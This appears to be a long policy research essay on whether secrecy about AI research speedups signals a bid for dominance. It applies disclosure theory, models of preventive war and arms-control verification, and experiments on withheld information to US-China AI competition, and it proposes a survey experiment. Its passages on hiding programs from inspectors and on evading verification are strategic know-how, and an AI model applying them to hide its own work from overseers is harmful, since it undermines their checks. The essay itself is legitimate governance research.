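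Even if many benign laboratories never publish their research speed, perhaps far fewer would suddenly stop after publishing it for years. A sudden stop can therefore be strong evidence of hostile intent, even in an industry where silence is normal.

### When a small probability is enough

An estimate of 12% means the program is probably benign, but the rival may still have reason to respond, depending on how much it stands to lose. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would cause the rival a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and a response would halve the chance of that loss. Responding then reduces the expected loss by up to 50 times the probability of a bid. If the response itself causes a loss of 5.5, it is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 11%, so the rival should act at 12% but not at the original 10%. Weak evidence can therefore change the decision if the rival was already close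 to the threshold.

Secrecy will usually not change the rival's response. A response with a downside of 1, such as some extra espionage, is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so the rival would do it with or without the secrecy. A preventive attack with a downside of 30 is worthwhile only above 60%, which is higher than secrecy alone produces anywhere in the table.

But these results depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the rival fears a loss of 1,000, the same attack is worthwhile above a probability of 6%. It would then be justified even before the rival noticed any secrecy, provided the harm to the rival from attacking was really no more than 30. Against a nuclear power, that harm could easily be as large as the loss the attack was meant to prevent. The calculation also assumes that a response makes the loss less likely. A crash research program or an attack might instead push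 a restrained government into seeking dominance.

A rival that acts on 12% still thinks that the program is most likely harmless, but that being wrong would be too expensive.

### Progress can be checked, aims cannot

Unraveling requires claims that the other side can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A research speedup is more like the diamond's weight, since an outside group with enough access can examine experiments, records and models to estimate how fast the work is going. Like the doctor's claim, a promise not to use the results to dominate others can't be settled by inspecting records, and the government that makes it may not know what its successors will do.

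Fast progress is easier to prove than slow progress. A developer can prove that its research is fast by showing what it has produced, but to prove that it is slow, it would have to show that it has no better system anywhere. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is extreme. Without that assumption, a slow developer cannot easily distinguish itself from a fast one that is hiding its best work. If the rival fears fast research, unraveling depends on slow developers being able to prove that they are slow.

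The argument that silence means the worst applies to progress, with the difficulties just described, but hardly at all to aims. Smith points out that Dye's model also covers managers who have information but no credible way to convey it. If no government can prove its aims, all governments are in this position, and a government's silence about its aims doesn't change its rival's estimate of them.

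The Bayesian calculation assumes less. It requires only that programs seeking dominance hide their progress more often than others do, even if none can prove their aims. A rival can therefore learn something about a program's aims from its secrecy, but how much depends on frequencies that nobody has measured, and the 95% and 80% in the example are assumptions. There are so few advanced AI programs, and no confirmed case of a bid for dominance among them, that a government would have to guess these numbers or borrow them from other technologies.

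Grossman offers a partial solution for qualities that buyers cannot check. A car's construction may be hard to judge, but a breakdown is easy to observe, so the seller can guarantee the car against breakdowns. Buyers can then conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee is trying to mislead them. This works because the buyer can collect if the car fails. A state could promise compensation if it ever used AI to dominate its rivals, but by then the rivals might be unable to collect, and no court could force the state to pay.

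The models also assume that the sender cares what the audience thinks. Smith notes that a manager indifferent to the share price has the same effect in Dye's model as one who knows nothing. The managers of an AI company may be thinking about customers and investors, and hardly at all about a foreign ministry. If so, they are not staying silent in response to the ministry's concerns, even if officials there believe they are.

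### Leaders and laggards both have reasons to hide

The remaining condition is that everyone agrees on which news is bad. In the apple example, everyone knows that more apples are better, but whether faster research is good news depends on the audience. Investors hope for a large speedup, while a rival government may fear one. Readers can therefore draw different conclusions from Anthropic's statement that its research had sped up at least 1.5 times. A reader who thinks the company wants to look fast should apply Grossman's reasoning and conclude that the figure is barely above 1.5, since the company would have claimed more if it could, but a reader who thinks it wants to look slow should suspect that the true figure is much higher.

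Silence is ambiguous in the same way. A leader may hide its speed to avoid provoking sanctions, espionage or an attack, while a laggard may do so to avoid losing investors or to keep a rival from pressing its advantage. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can harm a firm, and is more likely to do so the better the firm's news. Wagenhofer finds that such firms may disclose only moderate values and withhold both very good and very bad news.

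Suppose there are five equally likely research speeds, from 1 to 5, and only developers at speeds 1 and 5 stay silent. The average speed of a silent developer is 3, the same as for developers in general, so a rival that looked only at the average would learn nothing from silence. But silence raises the chances that a developer is at the top speed and that it is at the bottom speed, each from one in five to one in two.

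A rival preparing for the worst will treat a silent competitor as a leader, and half of the time that competitor will be a laggard. To find out which it is facing, the rival needs other evidence, such as the quality of released models, the movements of leading researchers or reports from its spies. A laggard could correct the mistake by admitting its weakness, but it would then lose the investors or the deterrent effect that it stayed silent to protect. Even then, a rival that could not inspect all of the laggard's systems might suspect that it was a leader hiding its progress.

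## Models of secrecy and reassurance between hostile states

In the disclosure models, a rival can only form an opinion of a silent developer. Hostile states can also attack, arm, spy or negotiate, and each knows the other can too. Political scientists have modeled such situations for decades, mostly with weapons in mind. In several of their models, secrecy leads to conflict even though nobody takes it as a sign of unusual hostility.

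### Why states hide their strength

War destroys things both sides value, so two states that could foresee its result should prefer to agree to a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker one 30, so both would be better off with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

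One obstacle is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If the stronger state has hidden its best weapons, the other side may think the stronger state would win only 30% of the time. The other side then expects 60 from war and won't settle for less, while the stronger state won't accept less than 50, so their demands add up to 110 when there is only 100 to share. The stronger state can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak state would announce the same thing to get better terms. Showing the weapons would be more convincing, but the opponent could then prepare against them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites later models in which a state hides its strength for this reason even though hiding it leads to war.

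A hidden research speedup could have the same effect. The danger here is that the rival underestimates the other side, becomes overconfident, and demands more than it can get.

Fearon's other obstacle is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. A state might have a 50% chance of winning a war today but a 90% chance next year. Its rival can expect 40 from fighting now and nothing from fighting next year, so by then it would have to accept almost any terms. Both would gain if the rising state kept sharing equally, but nobody could enforce a promise to do so, and the rival may prefer to fight now. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both obstacles to the development of superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

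Openness would help hostile states avoid misjudging each other's strength, but it would not make their promises binding. It may also make matters worse by showing the rival exactly how fast the balance of power is shifting.

### Attacking on suspicion

Economic growth shifts power whether or not anyone intends it to, but most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make, according to Debs and Monteiro (2014) in *Known Unknowns*. If a rival could see that choice perfectly, it would respond to a dangerous investment with a preventive attack. The government would expect this and not invest, so peace would hold. In an earlier summary, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro writes that when power shifts through such investments, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the state has invested.

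When the rival may fail to notice the investment, the government is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, possibly hitting a state that was not arming. It only needs to believe that an ordinary government would take a large advantage if it could do so unnoticed, not that this government is unusually aggressive. Secrecy is dangerous here because it weakens deterrence, even if it reveals nothing about either government's character.

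Research acceleration fits this model only in part. A speedup that outsiders cannot see makes a fait accompli easier. But companies automate their research mainly to beat other companies, and would do so even without a foreign rival, so a threat from Beijing has little influence on American companies. In this respect the speedup is closer to economic growth, which a threat of war does not prevent.

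Most models of preventive war also assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. In its model, shifts in power still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Secrecy could therefore delay an attack, because a rival that can't tell whether a laboratory's research has sped up by a factor of 1.2 or 3 may wait for better evidence.

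### How much openness a deal needs

A state that might arm could let its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman point out that arming, unlike resolve, isn't inherently hard to observe, because inspectors with enough access would see it. With good enough monitoring, an arms control agreement wouldn't depend on trust or on whether either side wanted dominance. They ask why states so rarely make such agreements.

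In their model, two states bargain over a set of disputed issues in repeated rounds. One may arm and the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either makes an offer or takes a costly action, which could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. The other state then secretly decides whether to invest in arms. An investment has some chance of success in each round, and both states can see when it succeeds. Before then, the monitoring state may detect the investment through its own intelligence, and is more likely to do so if the other state has opened itself to monitoring.

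A "closed" deal relies on intelligence alone. The monitoring state offers concessions and withdraws them if it catches the other side cheating. Leaving out the model's discount on future rounds, suppose that an attempt to arm costs 1, succeeds 20% of the time and is worth 30 if it succeeds. The attempt then brings an expected gain of 5. If the concessions are worth 10 and the monitoring state detects a share τ of failed attempts, cheating forfeits on average

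10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ)

This reaches 5 when τ is about 0.38, so intelligence that catches 38% of failed attempts is enough to deter cheating. If arming becomes quicker and succeeds 30% of the time, the expected gain rises to 8 and the monitoring state has to catch about 71% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Research acceleration would raise the requirement if it shortened the time between deciding to seek an advantage and gaining it.

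When intelligence alone is not enough, the states need an "open" deal, in which the arming state admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports information. If openness revealed only whether the state was arming, some such deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also learn where things are, how well they are defended and what else the state can do, which the monitoring state could use to attack or to arm more effectively. The deal must therefore also be secure, meaning that the monitoring state must still prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what it learns. Better terms can keep the monitoring state in the agreement only up to a point, because the arming state can always shut out the inspectors and arm instead.

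Under the transparency-security trade-off, no agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. Both states then arm or fight, although both would prefer not to.

The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest number to make little difference, but acknowledge that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms increase, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. The omission is a serious limitation for AI, where a commercial training run could easily look like a forbidden one.

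### How Coe and Vaynman tested it

The model predicts that states will make closed deals on arms that intelligence can track, open deals where inspections expose little, and no deals elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman compared these predictions with records of negotiations in three settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. For each negotiation, they asked how well officials thought they could monitor the other side unaided and how dangerous they thought inspections would be.

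The Cold War comparisons are the most informative, because the same two states negotiated twice over similar weapons. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, while the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without inspections.

Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to track. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but US officials came to fear what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. The second round produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which gave inspectors access to only one production facility. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

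The evidence fits the model but has weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman already knew how the negotiations had ended when they judged from documents how severe the trade-off was. The missile talks also succeeded under a new Soviet leader who wanted better relations in general, which may have mattered as much as the sensor. Still, the archives contain statements by officials on both sides who worried about the trade-off, so it was at least one reason for their decisions.

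Iraq is the case most relevant to whether secrecy is read as hostile intent. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors mainly because he feared for his own safety, but American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

### What a speedup figure would give away

A rival government could learn something from METR's speedup figure of 1.9 for Anthropic about how quickly its own laboratories might fall behind, but the figure would not show how large the lead already was, what anyone meant to do with it, or whether another laboratory was moving faster in secret.

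The acceleration figure alone reveals little, though it does show that automating research is worthwhile, which might persuade a hesitant rival to invest more. A low figure could also reveal weakness, much as British officials between the wars feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had.

METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to check the speedup figure. A Chinese inspector with the same access could learn which methods work, which employees to recruit, and perhaps how the company protects its models. A speedup figure is therefore safe to publish, but the evidence a rival would need to believe it is too revealing to share. A government that publishes only the figure is unlikely to reassure its rival much.

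Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep out the other side's spies. The CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. METR could hardly do this job between the United States and China, since it is American and depends on American companies for access.

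Another approach would build verification into the hardware. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a processor to each chip that produces checkable records of how the owner has used the chip. To guard against hidden backdoors, each bloc of countries could supply one of two processors that must agree before the chip works. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Patell and Guest note that the technology might still need several years of development. It could also measure the computing power used in a training run more easily than the pace of research, because that pace depends on the quality of the results.

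Inspectors have fewer secrets left to find in an open society like the United States, where journalists, courts and company blogs already publish a great deal. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States favored inspections during the Cold War partly because it knew less about the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union knew about it. The same asymmetry may lead American officials to see a Chinese refusal to open up as a sign of guilt, even though openness would be more dangerous for China than for the United States.

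### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe base their contrast between AI and nuclear technology on a more general account from a 2023 article, which *The Manhattan Trap* summarizes. They describe technologies by two properties. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how integrated the technology is in a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

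Agreements to control a technology are easiest when its uses are easy to tell apart and it is separate from everything else. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that attempts to control it as a whole will fail. But the paper treats a project to build superintelligence as an exception. It expects the project's enormous data centers to distinguish it from civilian work, and the project to remain separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeds. A state could reduce the exposure further by keeping the project's training computers separate from those that run its military systems.

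They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to do it with much less computing power. Research acceleration might bring this about, because automated researchers would work partly on finding more efficient algorithms. The acceleration also happens in companies' ordinary research departments, where the same AI agents may work on a new product and a successor model on the same day. An inspector would probably have to see nearly everything to separate the two.

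### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

Even if neither side can verify much, a leading state could try to show that it would not misuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine the United States' options if it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. They use the term "trampling" for the outcome rivals would fear most, the use of such an advantage against another country's survival.

The usual solution is a costly signal, a sacrifice that a state with worse aims would be unwilling to make. Patell and Guest show why simply giving up resources would fail here. Suppose a preventive war would leave either a restrained or an aggressive leader 20 worse off. An aggressive leader would also gain 100 from dominance if it avoided the war, so avoiding it improves its outcome by 120. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominance, so avoiding the war improves its outcome by only 20. The aggressive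 leader would therefore sacrifice more to appear restrained than a restrained leader would to prove that it is, so a rival that watched the United States make a great sacrifice for peace could reasonably conclude nothing about its aims.

Penalties for breaking a promise are more useful, since they fall only on a state that breaks it. In the example, a penalty above 100 would make even an aggressive leader keep the promise. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, but voters may not punish a leader for cheating a foreign adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest therefore consider material collateral. For instance, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

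Any such penalty has to be large enough for a future very different from the present. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Collateral worth a trillion dollars might seem enormous today but trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied, and that country might also be strong enough to take the collateral back by force.

They describe a separate type-shift problem, which arises because governments change. The restrained leader who makes the promise may lose the next election, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach, and disclosing today's intentions cannot rule out either change. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being trampled. Even if it is sure that the present government is restrained, it will hold back only while it believes the chance of the government later turning aggressive is at most 20%.

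Secrecy adds to these difficulties. One way to reassure a rival would be to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with trampling. But the rival would have to verify that the known systems have this property and that no others exist. American companies make the known systems harder to check when they hide their methods from competitors, and ruling out unknown systems might require tracking most of the country's computing power.

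Patell and Guest are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure. To fear trampling, it has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one and that the United States would want to use it. Suppose it gives these chances of 50%, 60% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The combined chance is then 24%, slightly above the 20% at which it would attack. Modest evidence of restraint that lowered the last figure to 60% would reduce the combined chance to 18%. A rival that was already certain of the first two would still see a 60% chance after the same evidence. Restraint may also only need to be temporary if the rival expects to catch up.

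This gives a leader a reason to stay quiet about its speed. If proof of fast research raised the second figure in the example from 60% to 90%, the combined chance would rise from 24% to 36%, and the same evidence of restraint would no longer be enough. Disclosing progress reassures a rival only if the progress is slower than the rival feared, or if the disclosure also includes credible information about the leader's aims.

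### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the best-known case against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The more careful the winner was, the less likely a disaster is. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn about their own capabilities and one another's.

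A version with two teams shows why. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and 1, and a safety level, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. Suppose each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and both know that one of them leads by 0.1. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without risking a loss, because at any higher level the other team could win by choosing a lower one. At 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.6, it would be 40%.

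The table gives the average chance of disaster in three variants of this game. Under milder hostility, each team values the other's safe victory half as much as its own. In the last column, capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill matters more relative to recklessness.

| What the teams know | Full hostility | Milder hostility | Full hostility, skill matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
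| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every column, which matches the original finding. But a government usually knows something about its own laboratories, so we need to compare the last two rows to judge whether rivals should share their progress. In that comparison, sharing leaves the average danger unchanged in one column, reduces it in another and increases it in the third.

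Teams that discover they are close cut corners, while a team that discovers it is far ahead can take more care. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager identify both effects in a more general model of technology races. The claim that transparency makes races more dangerous is therefore strongest for rivals that are nearly level and wrongly believe they are far apart. If American and Chinese laboratories were in that position, the harm to safety from publishing accurate research speeds could outweigh the gain in trust.

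In the race model, teams cannot attack each other, and a wide gap between them is the safest situation. In the models of preventive war, however, the trailing country has the most reason to attack when the gap is wide. Publishing a speedup that shows one country pulling away could therefore make the leader more careful but also give its rival more reason to attack.

### Whether a rival would attack over AI

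Writers on AI disagree sharply about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end, and Burdette and colleagues from the research organization RAND at the low end.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the prospect of attack as a possible source of stability. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", as an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which no state will dare to try for dominance if every state's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack. The threat works only if rivals can tell that a state is trying for dominance and know what to attack, so it depends on fairly effective espionage. Successful concealment would remove the deterrent, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, and a state that suspected it had missed something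 might attack early.

*The Manhattan Trap* agrees that a race could provoke an attack but treats this as a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war in three cases: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, they don't know about the project, or they believe they can win. They doubt the project could be hidden, because a rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Securing the project would also pose a dilemma, because a rival that can steal the results would erase the American lead, and one that can't may decide to attack.

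Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states could agree to hold back, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0, a state should hold back when it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to see more than a 50% chance, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it believed about the other. Secrecy lowers each state's confidence that the other is holding back, so it matters more as the payoff from racing alone grows.

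Burdette and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 article, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Co-author Karl Mueller considers both a motive and a judgment of risk necessary for an attack. Secrecy may have opposite effects on the two. It can strengthen the motive by making a rival fear the worst, but it also hides the laboratories, backup copies and key people that an attacker would have to find. A rival that can't tell what an attack would destroy has a good reason to spy before attacking.

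The disagreement depends largely on how visible a dangerous project would be. Both *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* are most convincing about a large, separate effort that satellites and spies could identify. If AI research instead sped up inside companies that already run huge data centers for ordinary customers, a rival might learn of it only gradually, as products improved, or from figures the companies chose to publish.

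## Experiments on how people interpret withheld information

A rival that depends on what AI companies choose to publish also has to interpret what they leave out. In the disclosure models, the rival does this perfectly, working out everything that silence implies, but real people don't. In some experiments they are too trusting of silence, and in others they dislike someone who withholds information more than someone who admits to something bad.

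### Guessing a number that someone withheld

The game with five equally likely numbers is the most direct test of unraveling. Jin and colleagues ran it at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants anonymously and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or report nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the true number. Everyone knew that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report.

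In theory, senders report every number above 1, and receivers who see a blank screen guess 1. Only some groups learned the true number after each round. The table combines all 45 rounds.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who stayed silent with a 1 | 89% | 89% |
| Senders who stayed silent with a 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Senders who stayed silent with a 3 | 20% | 15% |
| Senders who stayed silent with a 4 | 6% | 4% |
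| Senders who stayed silent with a 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender was silent | 2.26 | 1.90 |

Receivers without feedback were less suspicious of silence than they should have been. Their average guess was 2.26 when the number was hidden, while the average hidden number was 1.77. If they had ignored the silence, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so they lowered their guesses by about 60% of the correct amount. As a result, a sender with a 2 could benefit from hiding it, since the sender could expect a guess of about 2 after reporting it and a slightly higher one after hiding it.

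Receivers who got no feedback estimated afterwards that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but 42% had. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2.

The mistake persisted when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten and when they showed participants how often senders had reported each number. It also appeared in a version with ten numbers and, according to their online appendix, among 212 further participants at New York University. Only feedback after every round removed it. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46.

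If the numbers represented how restrained an AI program is, these receivers would judge a silent program less restrained than average, but far from the least restrained. That judgment would be too generous in the game, where every sender knew the number and could report it at no cost. But AI developers have innocent reasons for silence that the game leaves out, so the same judgment of a silent developer could be too suspicious.

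### Judging a person who refuses to answer

*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions. The Los Angeles Times describes several of them in *On job applications and dating websites, it’s better to reveal than to hide* (2016). In the first, 126 participants chose between two possible dates. One admitted to bad conduct, such as frequently failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The other had marked "choose not to answer" on some of the questions. Participants chose the one who admitted everything 64% of the time, even though, as Leslie John told the Harvard Gazette (2016), the person who withheld answers could be no worse.

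Another experiment separated participants' trust in a person from their guesses about what that person had withheld. Participants chose between two job applicants who had been asked for the lowest exam grade of their school career. One reported an F, and the other declined to answer. Participants guessed that the second applicant's lowest grade was higher than an F, but 89% still chose the applicant who had disclosed the F.

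Choosing to hide information seems to matter more than the information being missing. In two experiments, participants also saw a candidate whose answers were missing because of a supposed computer glitch, and they were least interested in the one who declined to answer. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* attributes the harm to lower trust and finds the same effect even when the hidden fact is flattering, such as having donated blood.

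Participants in the dating and hiring experiments judged silence much more harshly than the receivers in the Harvard number game did. One likely reason is that the refusal was more conspicuous. In the number game, skipping a report was one of two ordinary moves and left a blank space on the screen. In the dating and hiring experiments, "choose not to answer" appeared next to a direct question that other people had answered. John told the Los Angeles Times that her advice to disclose applies to direct questions where people expect an answer.

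The experiments also differ in what participants judged. Receivers earned money for guessing a number accurately, and disliking the sender could not help them. The daters and employers judged a person's character, usually in an imagined situation, and compared someone who hid information with someone who admitted something bad. None of these experiments varied only how conspicuous the silence was, so the effect of conspicuousness alone is uncertain.

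If it does matter how noticeable the withholding is, a developer that has never mentioned its research speed may attract less suspicion than one that refuses to answer a foreign government's direct question about it. Partial openness could also backfire, because redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic show readers where information is missing. A company that publishes nothing avoids this problem but tells the world less.

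Developers may not foresee this reaction. When participants imagined being job applicants who occasionally smoked marijuana, 70% chose not to answer a question about drug use. But participants acting as employers were more interested in applicants who admitted drug use. The senders at Harvard, by contrast, estimated receivers' average guess quite accurately after 45 rounds.

Judging a rival's aims is more like judging character than guessing a number. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* tests how people judge character when real money is at stake. Participants first chose whether to be generous or mean in dividing a sum. Other players then decided whether to trust them in a second game, and put far more trust in those who showed or claimed that they had been generous. They trusted people who stayed silent about the first choice about as much as people who admitted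 being mean, and the small differences could easily have been chance (p = 0.527). They put the least trust in people who had been mean while knowing that the second game would follow.

That is roughly what unraveling predicts when people withhold their aims. But some of these participants could prove how they had behaved in the first game, whereas a government can't prove what it will do with a lead in AI.

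### Whether people assume that secret means better

A hidden program might also look more advanced than it is. Travers, Van Boven and Judd found in three experiments that people infer quality from secrecy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also judged State Department and National Security Council documents to be of higher quality when they were secret.

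*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article by the researchers, reports that participants rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. Participants also tended to think a national security decision was wiser if it was based on secret information.

This applies most directly to stolen or leaked documents. A foreign analyst who found Anthropic's informal productivity polls in a stolen file might take them more seriously than one who read about them in METR's published report.

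The experiments concern the quality of information, not the progress of a program, so they don't show that people assume a secret laboratory has better technology. People may well assume this, since organizations usually guard what they value. The documents also came from the American government, in experiments about American foreign policy. People may give a hostile government's secrets less credit, or fear them more.

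*Unnamed but Reassuring* reports a related effect in two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, where messages from unnamed officials increased support for a covert operation more than messages from named ones did. The paper attributes the difference to what people inferred about the operation's success. A degree of secrecy can therefore make a government look competent to its own public, and a rival that drew the same conclusion would have more to fear.

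### Judging a rival state

Some scholars of international relations argue that states must assume the worst about one another, while others think peaceful states can send signals costly enough to be believed. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that little empirical work exists on reassurance between states. According to *Quick on the Draw*, most experiments on costly signals have tested threats. In its own experiment, people believed such signals only under certain conditions.

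Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested how people react when a state breaks a promise of peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military buildup in the 2030s, carried out by China in half the cases and by Japan in the other half. Some respondents in each group also read that the buildup could count as a departure from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

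Respondents judged Japan, an American ally, less harshly than China, a rival, for much the same conduct. Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not statistically significant.

Takei attributes the difference to a general habit of blaming outsiders' bad behavior on their character and insiders' on their circumstances. If Chinese officials share this habit, they may attribute a Chinese company's silence to commercial pressure and an American company's to a bid for dominance. The experiment does not show this, because all its respondents were American and none read about a secret.

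Takei's experiment is more relevant to a state that has promised openness and then stops disclosing, or gets caught lying. In an earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, which Takei summarizes, Americans also trusted China's assurances less, by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale, after learning that it had broken commitments in a different dispute. A false denial about AI might therefore make a state's promises on other subjects less credible. Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a country they no longer believed on other matters.

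Results like these may not hold everywhere. Takei and a colleague had earlier failed to replicate a finding that American voters punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it.

### From students to intelligence services

Intelligence analysts differ from these participants in ways that could make them either more or less suspicious. They expect deception, whereas the senders at Harvard could not lie. They can also look for more evidence before deciding, and colleagues review their conclusions. Analysts might therefore avoid the participants' naivety about silence, or they might habitually see deception where there is none.

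Experience alone may not help much. Players who got no feedback were still guessing too high after 45 rounds, and an analyst may wait decades to learn what a foreign laboratory was hiding. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence studies, argues that intelligence professionals probably overvalue secret information too. That is plausible, since they handle secrets every day, but the blog does not test it.

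Even the feedback analysts do get could push them toward suspicion. In the number game, receivers who learned they had been too trusting lowered their next guess about a silent sender by about 0.4 more than players in the version with fixed roles and no feedback. Receivers who learned they had been too suspicious did not clearly correct themselves. An intelligence service may learn even more unevenly, because a missed threat can bring a public inquiry while a false alarm may never be discovered.

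The number game also penalized guesses equally for being too high or too low, whereas a government may consider it far worse to miss a bid for dominance than to suspect one wrongly. Jin and colleagues had 26 players guess once more when the guess no longer affected the sender's earnings. The guesses rose by 0.2, possibly because some players had been punishing silence, but the rise was not statistically significant.

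The experiments therefore give better evidence of how people tend to interpret withheld information than of how strongly a government would react to it. They are also weak evidence of Chinese views of American secrecy, because participants in the foreign policy experiments were mostly American.

### An experiment on AI secrecy

None of these experiments varies the secrecy of an AI program. One that did could give all respondents the same description of a foreign program that has doubled its research speed. In every version, their own country's intelligence service has confirmed the speedup, so that secrecy cannot change what respondents know about it. The program would then behave in one of four ways:

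- it publishes the speedup
- it says nothing, like most developers
- it refuses to answer a direct question from the respondents' government
- it falsely denies the speedup

The program would belong to a rival for half of the respondents and to an ally for the other half. Each person would estimate how far ahead the program is and how likely it is to be part of a bid for dominance, then choose a response. Researchers would need to run the study in both the United States and China.

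A second version would leave out the intelligence report, so respondents would have to guess the speed whenever the program did not publish it. If secrecy alarmed respondents only in this version, the cause would be that they imagined a larger lead, not that the program hid its speed. Researchers could also add a developer that has never measured its speedup, like the candidate whose answers were lost in a computer glitch.

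Takei calculated that detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, takes about 392 people per group. The eight groups here would need 3,136 people in each country, which is feasible for an online survey but not for a study of serving officials. With 98 officials per group, or 784 in all, researchers could detect only effects at least twice as large.

An experiment could use further groups to test whether reassurance offsets secrecy. Patell and Guest use Quek's (2021) division of costly signals into four kinds. A state can incur the cost in advance, incur it in installments, incur it in advance but recover part of it later, or incur it only if it breaks its word. The secretive program described to each group could come with one of these signals or with none.

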